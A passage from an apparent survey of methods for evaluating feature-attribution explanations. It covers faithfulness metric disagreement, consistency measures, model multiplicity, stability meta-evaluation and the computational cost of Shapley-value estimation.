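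A test may also favour explanation methods that use the same operations as it does. *DocXEval* used the same baselines and feature groups to calculate the explanations and to score them. One of its metrics, faithfulness estimation, correlates attributions with the same kind of drops in output that occlusion calculates. As expected, occlusion and feature ablation, which replaces one group of features at a time, scored far better than the other methods on this metric. Plain gradients had a similar advantage in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tabular test, where the reference was almost the same as the gradient.

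*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that any metric can be turned into an explanation method by searching for the explanation that scores best on it. The paper does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the resulting explanations matched or beat those of established methods, including LIME, in a series of evaluations. A high score may therefore mean only that the method and the metric share a definition of faithfulness.

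Still, methods that remove features do not always score well on removal metrics. KernelSHAP also works by replacing features, and it did badly in *DocXEval* and on images in LATEC. Saifullah and colleagues attribute its poor result to using too few samples (200). Raw attention, which removes nothing, ranked second for faithfulness in *DocXEval*.

The advantage seems to depend on how closely a method's way of removing features matches the metric's. On images in LATEC, occlusion ranked 2nd on faithfulness correlation and 3rd on faithfulness estimation, but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove features cumulatively. Occlusion can do badly under cumulative removal because, in cases like the "*a* or *b*" model, it scores both features 0, the same as any irrelevant feature, and so gives no useful order for removing them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because occlusion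 ranked 3rd on region perturbation, which is also cumulative. Region perturbation removes patches, as occlusion does, so the size of the removed area may matter too.

Scoring explanations with a different baseline from the one that produced them would help separate faithfulness from the advantage of sharing a baseline. Repeating the comparison on models whose correct explanations are known would also help.

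### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues propose that most disagreement between faithfulness metrics does not come from measurement error. They divide a metric into three choices: the comparisons (which altered inputs to run the model on), the assessment (which changes in output count in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how to combine the assessments into one score).

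They reconstructed eight existing metrics in this form and proved that each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Attributions predict the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Larger drops for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
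| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Output falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed in steps | Output falls | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features perturbed | Output changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | All but the named features removed | Output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in steps | Output is high | Average |
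| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Lower-ranked features perturbed | Output does not change | Average |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, use the same assessment but differ in which features they remove. The scheme covers only metrics that keep the model fixed, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model.

An example from their paper shows that these choices can reverse a ranking. A model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only the first and second features, 7 with only the second and third, 6 with only the third and fourth, and 5 with only the first and fourth. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

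| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1st and 2nd | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2nd and 3rd | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3rd and 4th | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one metric. The first gives the effect of removing each feature alone and therefore has a perfect infidelity score. But its top two features produce very little of the output without the others, so it scores worst on sufficiency.

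Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons that faithfulness metrics disagree. Researchers might have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. All eight metrics use the model's outputs to assess an explanation, so they share a standard of accuracy. But each defines a different quantity, so calculating them more precisely would not make them agree.

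Shanklin and colleagues add that it is often unclear exactly what an explanation means. A list of important words could mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a prediction of how much the output will change or only a ranking. An explanation can't be properly tested until someone decides which meaning applies, and they argue that this decision has to be based on the explanation's intended use.

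### Explaining a refusal of credit

They test this argument on credit denials in the United States. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the "principal reasons". The requirement comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the government implements through Regulation B. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

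Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, so the explanation has to be true to the model. A factor that merely correlates with the ones in the model is not a valid reason. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice needs no numbers, so there is little point in penalizing an explanation for attributions on the wrong scale, as infidelity does.

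The interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in 2022. Their procedure combines related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation. A lender that uses the procedure therefore gives the reasons that score highest on that metric.

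One of these is the reference profile used as the baseline. The bank's researchers discuss several options but illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each measure. Suppose the denied applicant has eight years of credit history, the same as typical applicants who barely qualify, while the favourable profile has 15. The procedure could then count the applicant's credit history against them as too short, even though eight years was long enough for approval.

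Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, mainly because the notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application and what the applicant lacked. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One supports their choice, since it uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the averages of all applicants, so the law permits their choice but does not require it.

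The law gives even less guidance on factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) add a total of 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk score from correcting this factor alone |
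|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons in its notice would name late payments and inquiries if it ranks factors by Shapley shares, but credit history and utilization if it ranks them by the effect of correcting each one alone. If the utilization figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the Shapley-based notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score more than correcting either late payments or inquiries.

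Correcting one factor at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a short history *or* high utilization is enough to add a penalty of 8, and the applicant has both. As in the "*a* or *b*" model, correcting either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0 and the notice omits the factors behind the largest part of the risk score. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule against omitting a principal reason. Shapley values give each factor 4, so both appear in the notice.

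Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two rules and leave the assessment and aggregation to future work. Their case study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than their general argument might suggest. The intended use rules out some metrics and gives reasons to prefer others, but may not narrow the choice to one.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Hedström and colleagues see conflicting metrics mainly as a reliability problem. They warn that practitioners may unknowingly choose an inferior metric and therefore a less faithful explanation. On this view, researchers should find each metric's weaknesses and improve it or choose a better one. Klein and colleagues use many metrics for a similar reason, to limit the influence of any single flawed one.

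Some of the disagreement is clearly error. Faithfulness correlation did not keep its ranking after noise too weak to change the prediction, and monotonicity failed because of tiny fluctuations. The part of a drop in output that comes from unfamiliar inputs is also error, and should not count as evidence of faithfulness whatever the intended use. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* detected this error in pixel flipping by including random masks.

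Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors exist. They also concede that the choice of baseline can be either a source of error or part of the claim being tested. In a credit notice, the reference profile is part of the claim, because it determines whom the lender compares the applicant with. In an image, the colour that replaces a pixel is usually only a means of removing it, so a change in ranking when grey is swapped for black is better treated as error.

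Repetition can often separate the two. If a disagreement shrinks with more samples or new random draws, at least part of it was error. Repeating the calculation won't remove the disagreement over the "*a* or *b*" model.

Averaging the metrics does not resolve that kind of disagreement and can hide it. Suppose sufficiency is reversed so that high scores are good for both metrics. The explanation "*a*" then gets 1 for sufficiency and 0 for the other metric on the "*a* or *b*" model, and the reverse on the "*a* and *b*" model. The average is 0.5 in both cases, although the models behave differently. An average over many metrics also depends on which ones the researchers include, and five metrics that share an operation can outweigh one that does not.

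An engineer who wants to know whether fixing *a* would stop the alarm should therefore rely on comprehensiveness, which correctly shows that it would not. To find out whether *a* was enough to trigger the alarm, the engineer should use sufficiency, which correctly shows that it was. On a real network, the engineer would still have to check that the chosen metric gives stable scores and that the altered inputs resemble the model's training data.

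## Which explanations ought to agree, and how is consistency measured?

Running LIME twice on the same model and alarm can produce two different feature rankings. This difference is an error because it comes from LIME's random sampling. The rankings for an alarm may also differ between last month's model and a newly trained one, but both could be right, because the two models may rely on different features.

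Researchers use "consistency" for both comparisons and for several others. Whether a disagreement is a fault depends on what differs between the two explanations.

| Explanations compared | Is disagreement a fault? |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one method | Yes, because only the random sampling has changed |
| Nearly identical inputs | Only if the model treats the inputs alike |
| Different methods on one model | Only if both are supposed to calculate the same quantity |
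| Retrained models of equal accuracy | Not if the explanation describes the model, but it weakens claims about the data |
| Two implementations of the same function | Yes, if the explanation describes how the output depends on the input |

As an example of the last row, suppose one network calculates 2*x* directly, while another calculates 3*x* and *x* separately and subtracts. They return the same output for every input, so *x* should get the same score in both. Sarpong and Commey call this requirement implementation invariance. Occlusion meets it because it uses only the model's outputs. A method that added up the sizes of the network's weights would not, because it would give *x* a score of 2 in the first network and 4 in the second.

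Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" condition for Shapley values requires that a feature's score not fall unless its contribution does. It differs from all five because it compares models that behave differently. Suppose the alarm score with both features present rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and the other three scores stay the same. A high packet rate now adds 0.2 or 0.9, depending on which feature is added first, so its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The two explanations differ, as they should, and the condition holds. But a program that estimates Shapley values by sampling can still return different numbers on every run.

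### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the overlap between two explanations' top-ranked features. If one explanation's top three are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and another's are {*a*, *b*, *d*}, they share two of the four features that appear in either list, an overlap of 0.5. Some researchers divide by the length of the list instead, which gives 2/3 for the same pair, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret without its formula. Neither version accounts for order, so both give a perfect 1 to the rankings *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a*.

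With a list of length one, the measure becomes a flip rate. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) defines this as the share of texts whose most important word changes after a small change to the text. When several words tie for first place, the program picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost, because a random choice would look like instability.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. With *n* features and no ties, it is

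$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, the correlation is 0.8. If another 16 features follow in the same order in both rankings, it rises to 0.998, although the top three are no more alike than before. For more than two runs, researchers can average the correlation over all pairs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for LIME. Ten runs make 45 pairs.

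For nearly identical inputs, a measure can relate the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{0<\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert \phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert y-x\rVert}$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, the bars measure distance, and *r* limits how far the altered input *y* may be from *x*. Maximum sensitivity, a common metric, leaves out the division and takes the largest change in the explanation within the radius, while average sensitivity takes the mean. Saifullah and colleagues estimate both by adding random noise to the input. A random search can miss the worst case, so it can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. All these values depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying a method's scores by ten makes its sensitivity ten times as high without changing any ranking.

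The coefficient of quartile variation avoids the problem of scale. It is

$$\mathrm{CQV} = \frac{Q_3-Q_1}{Q_3+Q_1}$$

where a quarter of the values lie below *Q*₁ and a quarter lie above *Q*₃. If the middle half of a feature's scores over repeated runs lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the coefficient is 0.2, and it would also be 0.2 for scores between 0.04 and 0.06. A few extreme runs have little effect on it. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, describe their work on predicting flight delays as the first to apply it to attributions.

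The quartile coefficient of dispersion has two weaknesses as a measure of consistency. Attributions can be negative, so its denominator, the sum of the two quartiles, can be close to zero. With quartiles of −0.1 and 0.12, for example, the coefficient is 11. It also measures only spread. Islam and colleagues use it to compare one method's attributions with a reference set, but the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 for the same four features have identical quartiles and opposite rankings. The coefficient is better suited to repeated scores for a single feature, when those scores stay well away from zero.

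### How often do different methods disagree?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the usual starting point, begins with interviews of 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought that score sizes could not be compared between methods.

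Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, divided by *k*. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The other two are Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

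The researchers applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to two tabular datasets, one of news articles and one of photographs. For methods that relied on sampling, they used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, largely because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

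For news articles, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a harsh measure because if one explanation puts an extra word first and moves the others down one place, it falls to 0 even though the lists share 10 of 11 words. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient × input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random lists.

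For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

On COMPAS, the gradient methods formed two groups that disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients. The first two describe how the output responds to small changes, while the other two also account for the feature's value, so the groups measure different quantities. This kind of disagreement doesn't mean that either method is faulty. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which mathematical requirements the user prefers.

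KernelSHAP and the sampling method in Lee and colleagues' tests estimate the same quantity. If two such methods use the same baseline and disagree, at least one estimate is inaccurate.

Practitioners do not seem to have a good way of telling these cases apart. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS defendants to 25 researchers and industry practitioners. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of two conflicting explanations, they chose it 66.7% of the time. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

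### Repeated runs

Variation between runs is the easiest kind to interpret, because the user knows that the model and the input are the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a neural network that confidently classified a loan applicant as a bad risk. Two runs of the same SHAP estimator gave substantially different explanations of that output. A lender that used these explanations to justify a refusal might give the applicant different reasons depending on the run.

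*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also found that explanations can look stable on measures based on the size of the scores even when the top features change. For instance, if three features score 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 in one run and 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 in the next, the distance between the explanations is only 0.03, but the ranking is reversed. A reader who sees the scores can tell that the features matter about equally, but a ranked list alone would be misleading. Most of the data scientists in Krishna's interviews relied mainly on the top features.

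Other work reports that SHAP is almost perfectly stable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP's scores hardly varied between runs on two datasets. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP for logistic regression involves no randomness, so a given model always gets the same explanation. These findings are compatible because "SHAP" covers both exact formulas for simple models and sampling estimates for complex ones. Stability scores should therefore be reported for a particular estimator, model and number of samples, not for SHAP in general.

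More samples reduce the noise, but some other ways of reducing it change the explanations. SHAP fills in absent features using background cases, and a common shortcut uses K-means clustering to replace these with a few typical ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that this made repeated runs more alike, but the explanations sometimes differed sharply from those based on the full background data. A user who checked only the agreement between runs would have preferred the shortcut.

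Run-to-run variation also provides a baseline for other comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether sorting numerical features into ranges changes their attributions. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but in only two did they change more than when LIME was rerun on unchanged features. In some conditions they changed less, possibly because the explanations with and without ranges shared the same random seed (the number that starts the random sampling), while the reruns used new ones. So the ranges may still have had an effect, but a small one compared with LIME's own variation. Any study that reports an explanation as unstable should repeat the comparison with a few more seeds, which takes little computation.

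Unless a method is also rerun on the same input, random variation in its explanations can look like sensitivity to changes in the input. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP had much lower average robustness scores than DeepLIFT on tabular data, and left both out of the explanations it combined. DeepLIFT does not use sampling, so if the LIME and SHAP programs drew new samples for each altered input, some of the gap would have appeared even if the inputs had not been altered.

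### Equally accurate models

Many different models can have similar accuracy. Machine learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Two such models may use different features, as in the earlier case of packets per second and bytes per second, and faithful explanations have to reflect the difference.

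The random choices made in training are enough to make explanations differ between models with similar accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. It compared the most important features of models with nearly the best accuracy, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and another method that works backwards through the network. These features generally overlapped less when the initial weights were varied than when the data order or dropout was.

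When the researchers relaxed the accuracy threshold, many more models qualified, but their explanations agreed about as much as before, particularly for images. Varying the initial weights produced fewer models near the best accuracy than varying the other sources of randomness, yet the explanations of those models differed more. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same features.

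*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types that made the same predictions and found that their attributions still disagreed. This need not violate implementation invariance, which applies only if two models give the same output for every possible input. Two models can agree on every case in a dataset but differ on inputs between those cases, and most attribution methods use the models' outputs or slopes at such inputs.

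Researchers studying this kind of variation have to separate it from sampling noise. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* does this by explaining logistic regression models with SHAP. Each model's explanation is then fixed, so any variation must come from the models. LIME adds variance of its own, and the study never compares a LIME score with a SHAP score.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations of explanations should test agreement across models. An influential framework recommends the test, on the assumption that models trained on the same data should learn similar features. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) rejected it in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* because research on the Rashomon effect shows that such models often learn different features. They compared ordinary image networks with networks trained by contrastive learning,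 which places images of the same class close together in the network's internal representation and images of different classes far apart. They evaluated the explanations on five other properties, including faithfulness and stability under small changes to the input.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), a medical study, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It applied seven metrics to eight attribution methods on large collections of brain scans, and checked the metrics against local differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions and the judgements of radiologists. Many common metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence. The only one that did well throughout measured how stable explanations were across networks trained from different initial weights.

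The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. The brain study asked whether explanations point to real signs in the brain, which is a question about the data. If a region appears in the explanations of many independently trained networks, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Arrighi and colleagues mainly asked whether an explanation describes the particular network being explained, so other networks are irrelevant. The same is true for a hospital that wants to know why its own model misread a scan. Agreement across networks also can't rule out a shared error, since they might all have learned the same false pattern from the same scans.

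### Nearly identical inputs

If a small change to a photograph changes a network's classification from dog to cat, the explanation ought to change too. Many stability tests don't account for this. In one example from *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to each pixel value of an image. The network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. With another type of noise, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. A test that expects the same explanation for all these copies gives the explanation method a worse score because of the network's weakness.

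Kiourti and colleagues count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the network gives them the same class with nearly the same score. Their metric is the average distance between the attributions of such inputs. Finding suitable inputs takes a lot of computation because the researchers train a separate image generator for every image they test.

Equal outputs can still have different reasons. Suppose a monitor reports the load on the busier of two network links, so *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂). If the loads are 0.50 and 0.49 at one moment and 0.49 and 0.50 at the next, the output is 0.50 both times, but it comes from the first link and then from the second.

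| Method | First moment | Second moment | Change per unit of input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 |
| Shapley values (baseline 0) | 0.255, 0.245 | 0.245, 0.255 | 1 |

The gradient is correct at both moments, even though it looks a hundred times less stable than the Shapley values. At the first moment, slightly increasing the first link's load would raise the output, while slightly increasing the second link's would not. At the next moment, the reverse is true. The Shapley values are also correct by their own definition, and they hardly move because they average over larger changes. Both methods reverse the ranking of the links, so a flip rate would count them as equally unstable.

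### Do stability metrics detect instability?

Hedström and colleagues tested metrics by adding noise and checking whether the scores changed when they should. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), from Miró-Nicolau's group, instead used two cases where the correct stability result was known in advance. In the first, the researchers trained a decision tree and used its true explanations, which should count as perfectly stable. Maximum and average sensitivity both correctly gave these explanations a score of 0.

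In the second, they replaced both the model's predictions and the explanations with random numbers. A working metric should have scored 1, which they defined as severe instability. Maximum sensitivity scored 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010, which indicates almost perfect stability.

The researchers blame a rule in the versions they tested, which counts an altered input only if the model's prediction stays close to the original. It serves the same purpose as Kiourti and colleagues' definition of similar inputs, but it can hide the instability when the predictions are random. The scale may also explain part of the result. Sensitivity is a distance with no upper limit, so random explanations made of small numbers get a low score whatever the rule. The expected value of 1 is therefore less well justified than the 0 in the first test. A score of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing what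 random explanations of the same size would score.

The group returned to the subject in *Meta-evaluation of robustness metrics*, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026. In their later work on synthetic ground truth, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list this paper with three similar studies, including those by Tomsett's and Hedström's groups. The four studies examined different sets of metrics, but all found that many widely used ones have limited reliability and behave differently across experiments. Miró-Nicolau's group attributes this largely to the lack of an outside reference, which means that explanations have to be evaluated by their internal properties.

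### Stable explanations can be wrong

Suppose a program gives the packet rate a score of 3, the port 2 and the packet size 1 for every alarm and every model. Its explanations are identical across runs, similar inputs, retrained models and different implementations, so its top-three overlap and rank correlation are 1, and its sensitivity and coefficient of quartile variation are 0. No real method could beat these results, even though the explanations contain no information about the model.

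A test of stability therefore needs a companion test in which the explanation ought to change. One such test is to scramble the network's weights, and a program that always gives the same explanation would fail it. Another is to explain a different class for the same image, as Arrighi and colleagues did. Their contrastively trained networks had explanations that were more faithful and more stable under small changes to the input, but that differed less from class to class. The higher stability may be a real improvement, or the explanations may have become less responsive in general. The better faithfulness scores make the first more likely, but stability scores alone could not have distinguished between them.

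Agreement between explanation methods also does not by itself confirm that they are correct, on network traffic or elsewhere. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of a neural network's training, so that developers can set how much disagreement they will accept. The methods may then agree because the network has become simpler, in which case their explanations of it could well be accurate. But because the developers trained for the agreement, it is not independent evidence that the methods are correct. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, and an auditor who does not control the model or the explanation software has to allow for that even when every run gives the same answer.

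## What does a scaling test have to measure?

Repeated runs of SHAP or LIME agree more closely when the method draws more samples, but each sample requires another run of the model. A consistency score therefore means little unless researchers also report how much computation the method used. That amount can grow for four reasons.

| What grows | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 20 traffic measurements become 80 | How many altered inputs a method has to try |
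| Model size | A decision tree becomes a language model | How long each evaluation takes |
| Outputs to explain | Ten alarms become a million logged decisions | Total work, and whether a one-off preparation pays off |
| Cases per second | An office network becomes a national one | How many machines have to work at once |

A test should vary one of these at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took three seconds for a random forest and ten minutes for an image network. Both the model and the kind of input changed, so the timings do not show which change made the difference.

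### What Shapley values cost

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features. A program can reuse each output for all the features, so it needs only one evaluation per subset, or 2ⁿ for *n* features. At 1 millisecond per evaluation, 20 features take about 17 minutes (1,048,576 evaluations) and 80 features take about 38 trillion years (1.2 × 10²⁴ evaluations).

A program that computes exact Shapley values must evaluate the model on every subset unless it is given information about the model. Every subset's output has a nonzero weight in the formula, so two models that differ on a single subset have different Shapley values.

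The count also assumes one fixed baseline. Averaging over 100 background cases multiplies the number of evaluations by 100. Sarpong and Commey note that the observational version of Shapley values requires a separate statistical estimate of how the features depend on one another.

The usual alternative to the exact calculation is sampling. A program averages the changes in output over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. If a feature's change varies from order to order with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average over *m* independent orders has a standard error of

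$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error means doubling √*m*, so *m* has to be four times as large.

In the alarm model, a high packet rate adds 0.2 or 0.8 to the score with equal probability, so *σ* is 0.3. The packet rate's true Shapley value is 0.5, and the unusual port's is 0.4. Two features don't require sampling, but the example shows how often a sampled explanation would rank them in the wrong order.

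| Random orders | Standard error for the packet rate | Chance of ranking the port first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.06 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.04% |

The number of features does not appear in the error formula, but each order takes about one evaluation per feature. A hundred orders therefore need about 2,000 evaluations for 20 features and 8,000 for 80. Each feature's share of the output also tends to shrink as features are added, so an error of 0.03 that hardly matters with two features could rank 80 features in the wrong order.

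### Three ways to cut the cost

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles. A tree of depth 6 tests at most six features on the way to any leaf, so at most 64 combinations of present and absent features matter for that leaf, even if the data have 80 features. TreeSHAP doesn't list these combinations. It tracks only how many subsets of each size reach the leaf, then adds up the results over all leaves and trees. The work grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with each feature.

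In exchange, the user is limited to tree models. One version of TreeSHAP also restricts the choice of baseline, because when a feature is absent, it follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights each branch by how many training cases went down it.

A learned explainer shifts computation from explaining each case to training. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained a separate network to estimate all the Shapley values for a case in a single pass. Because Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, the network could learn by minimizing that error directly, without exact Shapley values as training examples. On tabular data and images, it was orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each case.

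Training an explainer saves computation only if it is used on enough cases. Suppose training takes a billion evaluations of the original model, and sampling takes 2,000 per case. Sampling would use as many evaluations as training after 500,000 cases, which a network monitor handling 10,000 cases a second reaches in 50 seconds and a clinic might never reach. The learned explainer also makes errors that running it again does not reduce. These are likely to be largest on inputs unlike its training data, which on a network may include new kinds of attack. The explainer also has to be retrained when the original model changes.

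Grouping features reduces *n*. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, however many features they contain. Some methods for text first score paragraphs, then divide them into sentences or words. But if one sentence adds 2 to the output and another in the same paragraph subtracts 2, the paragraph scores 0, and a method that divides only the high-scoring paragraphs will miss both. Grouping can also improve the scores, as it did for the time series on which KernelSHAP performed badly when it treated each point separately.

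### A budget for 10,000 cases a second

Suppose a network monitor handles 10,000 cases a second, and each explanation requires 2,000 evaluations of 1 millisecond each. One explanation then takes 2 seconds of computing. Explaining every case would create 20,000 seconds of work each second, which requires 20,000 workers running in parallel. The operator can reduce this load in several ways.

| Plan | Workers | What it gives up |
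|---|---|---|
| Explain every case with 2,000 evaluations | 20,000 | – |
| Use 500 evaluations | 5,000 | Sampling error doubles |
| Put the features into five groups and calculate exactly | 320 | Scores for single features |
| Explain only alarms, 1 case in 1,000 | 20 | Explanations of attacks the monitor missed |
| Use a learned explainer that takes 1 millisecond | 10 | The ability to reduce the error with more samples |

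Adding workers does not necessarily make a single explanation faster. With one worker per case, an operator still waits 2 seconds for an explanation. The evaluations for a case are independent, so 200 workers could share them and finish in about 10 milliseconds, although the total work would stay the same. A scaling test therefore has to report both the delay for one case and the number of cases completed per second.

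A scaling test should plot the quality of explanations against the computation used to produce them. If it measured only run time, the 500-evaluation plan would look four times as good as the 2,000-evaluation plan, although they use the same method, and a program that returned fixed scores for every alarm would beat both. With the plot, an operator can find the best method for a given amount of computation, which may not be the best one when more is available.

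Measuring the quality of an explanation requires a reference, and for Shapley values one is sometimes available. With 20 features, a researcher can compute the exact values in 17 minutes per case and measure how far each faster method is from them. With 80 features, TreeSHAP can compute exact values for a tree model, and the researcher can compare them with estimates from sampling methods that run on the same model without using its tree structure. Both tests measure only how accurately a method estimates Shapley values, not whether Shapley values were the right thing to calculate.

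### Interactions among hundreds of words

For a language model, the features are usually tokens (words or word fragments), and a prompt may contain thousands. Their effects depend heavily on one another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the phrase "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two together.

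Scoring each combination of words directly takes a lot of computation. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and 8 trillion groups of five, and earlier methods for finding interactions worked for only about 20 features. SPEX works for about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves few words.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term adds a fixed amount when an even number of its words are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. SPEX chooses which words to hide so that this groups huge numbers of terms into a few hundred sums. If a sum contains only one large term, hiding further patterns of words either flips the sum's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to the term. The series of signs then identifies the term's words, just as an error-correcting code recovers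 a message from a noisy signal.

At SPEX's standard settings, the number of evaluations grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 takes only 50% more evaluations. This assumes that the number of important interactions stays the same, but a longer text may well contain more.

SPEX takes about 20,000 evaluations even for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many because it also assumes that when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. This held more than 80% of the time in the paper's checks on two tasks. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the language model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

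Both papers measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are missing:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present, *f̂*(*S*) is the prediction from the explanation, and *f̄* is the average output. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

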